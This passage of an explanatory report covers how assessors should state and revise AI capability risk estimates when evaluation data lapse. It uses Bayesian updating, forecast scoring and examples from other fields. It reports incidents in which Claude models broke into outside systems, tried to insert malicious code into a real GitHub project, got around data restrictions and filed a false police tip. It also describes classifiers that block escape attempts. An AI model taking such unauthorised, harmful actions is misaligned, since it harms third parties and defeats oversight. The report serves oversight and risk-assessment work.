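Some of the sentences were themselves confusing. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. Such wording may have raised some estimates, though Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. A later survey of about 10,000 people in 24 countries had similar results. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% interpreted the terms as the IPCC intended. Adding numbers raised this to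 40%.

Whether a low probability is worded positively or negatively matters too. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. Participants thought fewer scientists agreed about an outcome when scientists called it "unlikely" than when scientists said it had "a small probability", although the two phrases meant equally low chances. The findings are about climate science, but they suggest writing "a 14% chance that the model has passed the threshold" instead of "unlikely to have passed it".

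Many organisations worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, one group read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

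Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while the verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. The range hardly changed trust in the people who produced the number, but the verbal warning lowered it by 0.21 standard deviations. In a field experiment on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers each saw one of three versions of a story about unemployment. Those who saw a range thought the figure was less certain but trusted it as much as the others did.

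In the third experiment, a range lowered trust when it appeared without a best estimate, but not when it appeared beside one, so an assessor should give both, as in "14%, with a range from 3% to 39%". The assessor should also say that the range is wide, because in the second experiment halving or doubling its width barely affected how uncertain people thought the number was.

These experiments tested statistics about the present, and their ranges were mostly much narrower than the one in the worked case. They did not test warnings about the quality of the evidence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same pattern for Covid-19 statistics in a survey experiment with 10,519 people. Older research on environmental health risks, which are closer to AI risks, had more mixed results. The review *Communicating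 uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

### "Not tested", "not found" and "ruled out"

When an assessor writes "we found no evidence of dangerous capability", one possible meaning is that nobody looked. Britain's AISI could truthfully have written this about Claude Mythos 5.1 at its release, because AISI had not had access to the model.

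If somebody looked for a risk and found nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how good the search was. NPR reports that OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that time and ended up with "4 business days (6 calendar days)". A voluntary standard adopted by several evaluators advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Even a long search covers only certain settings, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to be sure the results mean much outside them.

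Alternatively, the tests may have been good enough to rule out the danger. When OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, it admitted that its evidence did not meet this standard.

The worked case shows how much the three differ. The table uses the earlier false-alarm rate of 10%, and "ruled out" means a chance of at most 1%.

| What happened | Chance that the model has crossed |
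|---|---|
| Nobody tested it | 14% |
| A test that detects 60% of crossings found nothing | 6.7% |
| A test that detects 80% of crossings found nothing | 3.5% |
| A test that detects 95% of crossings found nothing | 0.9% |

An assessor who writes "ruled out" should state the probability they mean by it, because no test can reduce the chance to zero.

### Two statements about the same model

Suppose the developer in the worked case last tested its model on 2 March and publishes a statement on 2 November. A poor one would read:

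> Our evaluations have found no evidence that the model has dangerous cyber capabilities.

This is true, because the March test put the horizon at 8 hours, far below the threshold of 64. But it would be just as true in March of the following year, when the chance of a crossing would be 50%. A better statement would read:

> We estimate a 14% chance that our model can now complete half of the cyber tasks that take a skilled person 64 hours. At that level, our rules require stronger safeguards. The 14% is not the chance of an attack. The evidence is weak because our last cyber test was on 2 March and we have trained the model further since then. We suspended testing when a routine inspection found that our test network was not fully sealed. No model had escaped, so the suspension is not itself a sign of danger. The estimate assumes that abilities double every four months. If they have grown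 at the slowest rate we consider plausible, the chance is 3%, and at the fastest it is 39%. A sudden leap in ability would also raise the chance. We have applied the stronger safeguards since 14 September and will keep them until a test gives us good reason to remove them. We will review this statement by 2 December, or sooner if we get a test result, make a major change to the model or its tools, or learn of a serious incident.

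The safeguards began on 14 September, about 6.4 months after the test, because the old result expired then. The review is only a month away because the chance will have risen to about 23% by then if nobody has tested the model.

A regulator who reads the poor statement would probably assume the tests are recent and cover the current model. The regulator might then let the developer give partners a version without filters, and would have no reason to ask when testing will resume. With the better statement, the regulator can see that the cyber evidence has expired, check the safeguards are in place, and challenge the assumed growth rate.

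The poor statement could mislead the developer's board into cutting the stronger safeguards, which look like a waste of money if nobody has found a danger. The better statement explains what the safeguards are for. It also gives the board a reason to repair the test network, since a good test would probably show that the model is below the threshold and let the company drop the extra safeguards.

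Members of the public would probably take the poor statement to mean that the model is safe, and they could reasonably feel misled if a test in December showed that it had passed the threshold. A headline writer could misreport the 14% in the better statement as the chance of a catastrophe. The developer can reduce that danger by adding a short version for people who will not read the rest: "The model has probably not reached the level at which we must strengthen its safeguards, but there is about a one in seven chance that it has. We have not tested it since March, so we are using the stronger safeguards for now."

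### When the evidence is confidential

The best evidence is sometimes secret, as when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the company's research speed. An assessor can still publish the probability, the default and the review date, and describe the secret evidence in general terms, including its age and who has checked it.

An assessor can publish two probabilities, one based only on public evidence and one that also includes the secret evidence. If these are 14% and 30%, a reader can use Bayes' rule to work out that the secret evidence is about 2.6 times as probable if the model has crossed the threshold as if it has not. This reveals how worrying the evidence is without revealing the hacking technique behind it, which is usually what an attacker would want. If even the direction of the evidence is sensitive, the assessor can publish only the first probability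 and say that it leaves out some evidence.

Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on the assessor, so the assessor should disclose anything that might bias the judgement. NPR quotes METR's admission that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

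### When someone wants a yes or no

A minister or chief executive may not want a range and may just ask whether the model is safe. If the estimated risk is 14%, answering "yes" would be right about six times in seven. But an assessor who did this for ten such models, with independent risks, would have a 78% chance of being wrong at least once.

The assessor can usually give a firm answer about what to do. In the worked case, the answer to "Should we keep the stronger safeguards?" is clearly yes, even though the model has probably not crossed the threshold, and the answer to "Can we release the version without filters?" is clearly no. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, as an assessor would by answering every question with "we cannot be sure".

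### When readers stop listening

Repeated warnings lose their force, particularly when nothing bad follows. If an assessor warns seven times that a model has a 14% chance of having crossed the threshold, about six of those models will probably not have crossed it. Readers may conclude that the assessor exaggerates, even though accurate estimates would produce this result. The assessor can explain this more easily later if each warning stated the number. Readers cannot check a statement like "we cannot rule out a crossing" against what happened.

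The wording can also hide changes in risk. In the worked case, the chance of a crossing is 3.4% after six months and 23% after nine. "We cannot rule out a crossing" would be true both times, so a regular reader would not notice that the risk had risen almost sevenfold. ODNI requires analysts to explain how a judgement has changed since the last one and to avoid boilerplate. An assessor can do this by opening each update with the change ("up from 14% to 23% since November, because nobody has tested the model") and leaving the background to the end.

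Separating routine updates from warnings also helps. The assessor can revise the figure every month on a public page, and contact the regulator and the board directly only when the change calls for a different decision. In the worked case, a figure of 2.1% justified monitoring and restricted access, 9.4% justified the full safeguards, and 60% would justify a halt. The assessor would therefore send three direct warnings in about 13 months.

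## Revising the judgement when data return

Suppose the developer in the worked case repairs its test network soon after its November statement and tests the current model. It measures a horizon of 20 hours, with the usual standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. In the statement, it had estimated a median horizon of 32 hours and a 14% chance that the horizon had passed 64 hours.

Before publishing the new result of 20 hours, the assessor should check that the new test measures the same thing as the old one. The assessor should then combine the result with the projection, check how accurate the projection was, correct the published record, and only then decide whether to lift the precautionary default. An assessor who decides about the default first may favour whichever reading of the result supports that decision.

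### Checking that the new test measures the same thing

In March 2026 METR corrected the way it calculates time horizons, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. The models had not changed, but someone comparing a February figure with an April one could have concluded that a developer had lost ground. A 20% cut is 0.32 doublings, enough to hide almost six weeks of growth at the rate in the worked case. A correction to the calculation is fairly easy to handle, because the assessor can recalculate the old figures in the same way without rerunning any models.

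Changes to the test itself are harder to undo. After its incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the run and alerts a person. It also asked its testing partners to define what is in scope and confirm that each challenge can be solved. Ending runs early will tend to lower a model's score, while removing impossible challenges will tend to raise it. Even an unchanged model could therefore score higher or lower after the pause than before it.

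The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. To compare verdicts from before and after such a change, an assessor has to apply the same threshold to both.

When a test has been rebuilt, the best way to make its results comparable with earlier ones is to run some older models on it. If the developer has kept the model version it tested in March, the difference between that version's results on the old and new tests estimates how much higher or lower the new test scores. The estimate is noisy because each result has a variance of 0.25, which gives the difference a variance of 0.5. Averaging the differences for four older models reduces the variance to about 0.13. This works only if the new test shifts every model's result by the same amount,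 which Costa's comparison of METR's two task sets gives some reason to doubt.

### Combining the result with the projection

Let *m* be the projected value and *v* its variance, and let *y* be the new result and *w* its variance. If both errors follow normal distributions and are independent, Bayes' rule gives each possible true value *x* a probability density proportional to

exp[−(*x* − *m*)² / 2*v*] × exp[−(*x* − *y*)² / 2*w*]

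The product is another normal distribution. Its peak is where the slope of the combined exponent is zero:

(*x* − *m*)/*v* + (*x* − *y*)/*w* = 0

Solving for *x* gives the new estimate:

*x* = (*m*/*v* + *y*/*w*) / (1/*v* + 1/*w*)

This is an average that weights each number by its precision, the inverse of its variance. The precisions add, so the new variance is 1 / (1/*v* + 1/*w*), which is smaller than either *v* or *w*.

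On the scale of doublings, 32 hours is 5 and 20 hours is 4.32. The projection's variance is 0.88, so its precision is 1.14. The new result has a variance of 0.25 and a precision of 4. The new estimate is

(1.14 × 5 + 4 × 4.32) / 5.14 = 4.47

which is about 22 hours. The variance is 1/5.14 = 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.44. The threshold of 64 hours is now 3.5 standard deviations above the estimate, and the chance that the model has passed it falls from 14% to about 0.03%.

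Suppose the developer rebuilt the test during the gap and has not run any older models on it. If the rebuilding could have shifted results by about one doubling in either direction, the assessor adds 1 to the new result's variance.

| | Same test | Rebuilt test |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the new result | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Weight on the new result | 78% | 41% |
| New median | 22 hours | 26 hours |
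| 95% interval | 12 to 40 hours | 10 to 70 hours |
| Chance of being past 64 hours | 0.03% | 3.7% |

The same 20-hour reading is therefore far less reassuring from an unfamiliar test. Running four older models on the rebuilt test would lower the chance to about 0.2% if they showed no overall shift.

The 3.7% also excludes the possibility of a sudden leap, which the assessor had earlier given a 15% chance. If the result comes from the same test, a leap becomes so unlikely that including it hardly changes the estimate. With the rebuilt test, a leap still has a 6% chance, and including it raises the chance of a crossing from 3.7% to 5.3%.

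A new result is also evidence about the growth rate. The horizon appears to have grown by 1.3 doublings in eight months, where the assessor expected 2, but measurement error and random jumps could explain most of the difference. A fuller version of the calculation lowers the estimated rate only from 0.25 to 0.23 doublings a month. An assessor who divided the observed growth by eight months would get 0.17 and would project too little growth during the next gap in data.

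### First results that are unrepresentative

The first data collected after a gap can be accurate but unrepresentative. A long federal government shutdown in 2025 stopped the US Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting consumer prices. Price collectors normally work throughout the month, but in November they could not start until the 14th, so they collected prices in the second half of the month, when many shops were offering holiday discounts.

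AI tests can go wrong in a similar way, because developers choose which tests to restart first. The tests that are easiest to make safe probably give a model the least freedom, and the model may do worse on them than it would on the tests still suspended. A developer might also run a test several times and publish only the most reassuring result. If the true horizon is 20 hours, the lowest of three results will typically be about 15 hours. The assessor should ask for every run since the test restarted.

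Tests that recreate a past incident may not show how a model would behave on a live system. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic simulated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the simulated runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is good evidence that the newer models behave better in that situation, but weaker evidence about their behavior on a live system, because they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results carry over.

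### Scoring the interim forecast

The assessor should record the final forecast before seeing the new result, because it is easy to misremember having expected a result after seeing it. The forecast and the result both contain error, so the difference between them should have a standard deviation of √(0.88 + 0.25), or 1.06 doublings. The actual difference was 0.68 doublings, which is unremarkable because it is less than one standard deviation.

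Comparing the forecast with its rivals is more useful. A result of 20 hours was about three times as probable under the projection as under carry-forward, and about 2.5 times as probable under METR's slowest growth rate as under its fastest. An assessor who began by giving the three growth rates equal weight should now give them 44%, 39% and 18%, from slowest to fastest, so one result cannot settle which rate is right.

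The 14% requires a different score because it is the probability of an event that either happened or didn't. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with a crossing counted as 1 and no crossing as 0, so lower scores are better. Assuming the model had not crossed, the forecast scores 0.14², or about 0.02. Carry-forward, with its probability of one in a billion, scores almost exactly zero and looks better.

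This is why a single score means little. If 14 models had crossed in 100 similar gaps, forecasts of 14% would average 0.120 and carry-forward 0.140. The logarithmic score separates them more sharply, with averages of 0.41 for the 14% forecasts and 2.9 for carry-forward. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it heavily penalises someone who was nearly certain and wrong. Severe overconfidence is the main danger in a data gap, so an assessor should probably report both scores.

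A good score for the forecast also doesn't show that the default was right. A 14% chance that the model was above the threshold was enough to justify the safeguards, even though the model turned out to be below it.

Assessors can score a forecast made during a gap in evaluation data only if the data return. If developers are slower to resume testing the models that worry them most, the scored forecasts will come mainly from the less dangerous cases, and forecasters who underestimate risk will seem more accurate than they are. Assessors should therefore keep a list of unscored forecasts and publish it with the scores.

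### Correcting the published record

Anthropic revised both the number of its 2026 incidents and its explanation for them. On 30 July, a week after it began searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company reported three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. These runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems.

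The correction also changed the estimate of how long the company had gone without noticing. Members of Congress put it at roughly three months in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, but for the January incident it was about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that matched. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

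This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but it does not prove that there were only four incidents. A search that detects only 55% of incidents could still find all four known ones. That rate is the 95% lower bound if the assessor initially considered every detection rate equally likely. The known incidents may also be easier to find than others, since somebody had already found them.

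Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed more than its count of them. In July, it described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", reasoning that Claude had attacked real systems because Claude believed they were part of a simulation. By 31 August, the company had added two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness, and listed the questions it had yet to answer. On 9 September, it withdrew the July explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

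Two experiments led to the change. In the first, Anthropic took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such a sign at only 1% of its actions. In the second, Anthropic added evidence that the systems were real and replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. With this evidence, the model acknowledged that the systems might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it was no less likely to go ahead.

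The most hopeful evidence from July also weakened. An internal research model had stopped its attack once it identified its target as real, and Anthropic had suggested, with caveats, that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. But in most replays the same model continued the attack, so the company now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

Later findings may in turn limit how far the September account applies. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 outright that it was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route for uploading the package. But in a separate test by Britain's AISI, it tried to insert malicious code into a real project on GitHub. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found in October that the model continued even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people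 with no connection to the test. The two experiments differed in many ways, but an assessor should no longer count on a clear warning to stop this model.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, identifies one such form as a false tip to the Philadelphia police about a homicide. The White House said these cases were discovered in late September, after the wide search. Anthropic considers them much less severe than the four incidents, so they are consistent with the search's result of "no other cases of similar or worse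 severity", which left open the possibility of less severe ones.

So far, this account rests mainly on Anthropic's own work. METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts, but it does not appear to have published its findings by early November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* distinguishes this investigation from METR's November report on research speed. An October METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is also separate from the investigation and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report.

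It was reasonable for Anthropic to publish quickly in July, and it corrected itself within six weeks. But the first post was too confident about the cause. Anthropic promised in the post to update it if details changed, and added a note on 3 August correcting the name of an evaluation, but it has not added a notice that there was a fourth incident or that it has withdrawn the explanation. A correction should appear where people will find the original claim. It should give the old and new statements and say whether the change came from new data, a different test, an error or a new interpretation.

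Anthropic handled another correction more clearly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's February risk report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models. Anthropic then revised its judgement of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery made other unknown problems of the same kind more likely. An assessor who finds a gap in the records should likewise consider other gaps more likely, because the first is evidence of how carefully the records were kept.

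New access can also change one judgement about the past but not another. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR, which had seen extensive private data, thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. An assessor who had published that the risk was low and that the threshold had not been crossed would need to correct only the second judgement.

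### Periods that must stay marked unknown

Some missing data can never be recovered. After the 2025 shutdown, the BLS could not collect October's prices retroactively, so it published no overall consumer price index for that month. The calculation for later months still needed October values, so for many prices, including rents, the BLS carried earlier values forward.

Rents show how this distorted later figures. The BLS divides its sample of rented homes into six groups and checks each group every six months. It takes the sixth root of the six-month change to get a monthly change. When collectors missed the October group, the BLS carried forward that group's April rents, so the index showed no change in rents for a month.

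Suppose rents were rising steadily at 3% a year, or about 0.25% a month. The rent index would be 0.25% too low from October until the following April, when collectors returned to the same homes. They would find a full year's increase, but the calculation would spread it over six months, so the index would rise by about 0.5% in April. The annual rate would at first be too low, at 2.75%. From October 2026 to March 2027 it would be too high, at 3.25%, because the comparison would start from the months when the index was too low.

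Carrying the last test result forward through a gap in the data can create a false slowdown followed by a false surge. Anyone fitting a growth rate to AI results should therefore leave the gap empty. Drawing a straight line between the tests on either side causes a similar problem if a later reader mistakes the points along it for measurements.

After the gap, collectors could observe the price level again. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a harder problem in Iran, because it needed to know what had happened while it could not watch. It calls an unbroken record of events "continuity of knowledge". In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. For more than a year, many of the agency's cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and inspectors could not see them. In June 2022 Iran had 27 cameras removed, including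 those at workshops that made centrifuge parts.

The IAEA put some cameras back in 2023 but continued to report that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges. The cameras could show what the workshops made from then on, but not how many parts they had made before or where those parts had gone. Inspectors can count the centrifuges they are shown, but the count does not rule out others elsewhere.

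AI assessors can recover only some of the missing information through later tests. An ability usually lasts, so if the developer's model has not passed 64 hours in a November test, it probably had not done so in the summer either. But if nobody kept the logs of an agent's runs, a later test can show only what the agent was able to do, not what it did. The assessor should permanently mark such a period "unknown", rather than "no incidents", even if later records are clean.

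An arrangement like the one Iran ended in 2022 could prevent some of this loss. A developer that refuses an evaluator access, or suspends a test, can still store its transcripts and model versions where it cannot alter them, so that an evaluator can examine them later.

### Deciding whether to lift the default

The developer added the stronger safeguards when the chance of a crossing passed 5%, and a simple rule would be to remove them once it falls below 5% again. This rule causes no difficulty after the unchanged test, when the chance is 0.03%. After the rebuilt test, when it is 3.7%, the developer could also remove the safeguards, but abilities are still growing, so without another test the chance would be back above 5% in about nine days.

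Setting the bar for lifting the default lower than the bar for imposing it, at 2% for example, would prevent this. It would also leave room for what the calculation omits, including the sudden leap that raises 3.7% to 5.3%, and for a developer that picks a favourable moment to test. The choice of bar matters most when the test is poor. With the same test as before, the developer would need a result below about 35 hours to reach 2%, or 41 hours to reach 5%. With the rebuilt test, those limits would be about 14 and 24 hours.

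The case against having two bars is serious. If the safeguards prevent a loss 20 times the burden they impose when the model has crossed the threshold, then at a 3% chance of crossing they prevent a loss only 0.6 times that burden on average. Requiring a developer to keep them at 3% therefore burdens the developer, and the defenders who cannot use the model freely, more than the safeguards are worth. Two developers with identical evidence would also face different rules because one had been more cautious earlier. A developer that knows this may resist applying the safeguards at all, or argue for a lower estimate of the risk.

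Switching costs partly answer the objection. Suppose the developer lifts the default at exactly 2%, using the unchanged test. The chance would return to 5% in about two weeks, and lifting would save roughly five days of the safeguards' running costs, after allowing for the extra risk. If removing and restoring the safeguards costs more than that, the developer is better off leaving them in place. If it costs as much as running them for a month, the bar for lifting the default should be about 0.2%. The two developers therefore do differ, because only the more cautious one would have to pay to switch.

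The 2% figure is therefore only an example. If a developer can turn a filter off and on in an afternoon, the effort of switching gives it little reason to set the bar far below 5%, but a developer whose safeguards take two months to rebuild should set it much lower. The incentive problem remains, which is a reason to agree on both bars, as well as the expiry date, before a gap begins.

Lifting the safeguards in stages reduces the disagreement. In the worked case, monitoring and restricted access were worth having if the chance was above 2.1%, but the other safeguards were worth having only if it was above 9.4%. After the rebuilt test, the chance is between 3.7% and 5.3%, so the developer could keep monitoring and restricted access, which cost a quarter as much as the full set, and drop the rest. Anthropic also restarted its paused training in stages. By the end of August most of it was running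 again, but some high-risk environments were on hold until a person reviewed them, and others until an improved classifier was ready.

Whatever bar the developer uses for lifting the extra safeguards, it should schedule the next test before lifting them. Even the reassuring result from the unchanged test would justify ordinary safeguards for only about ten weeks, compared with 6.4 months for the March result, because the model is now more than one doubling closer to the threshold.
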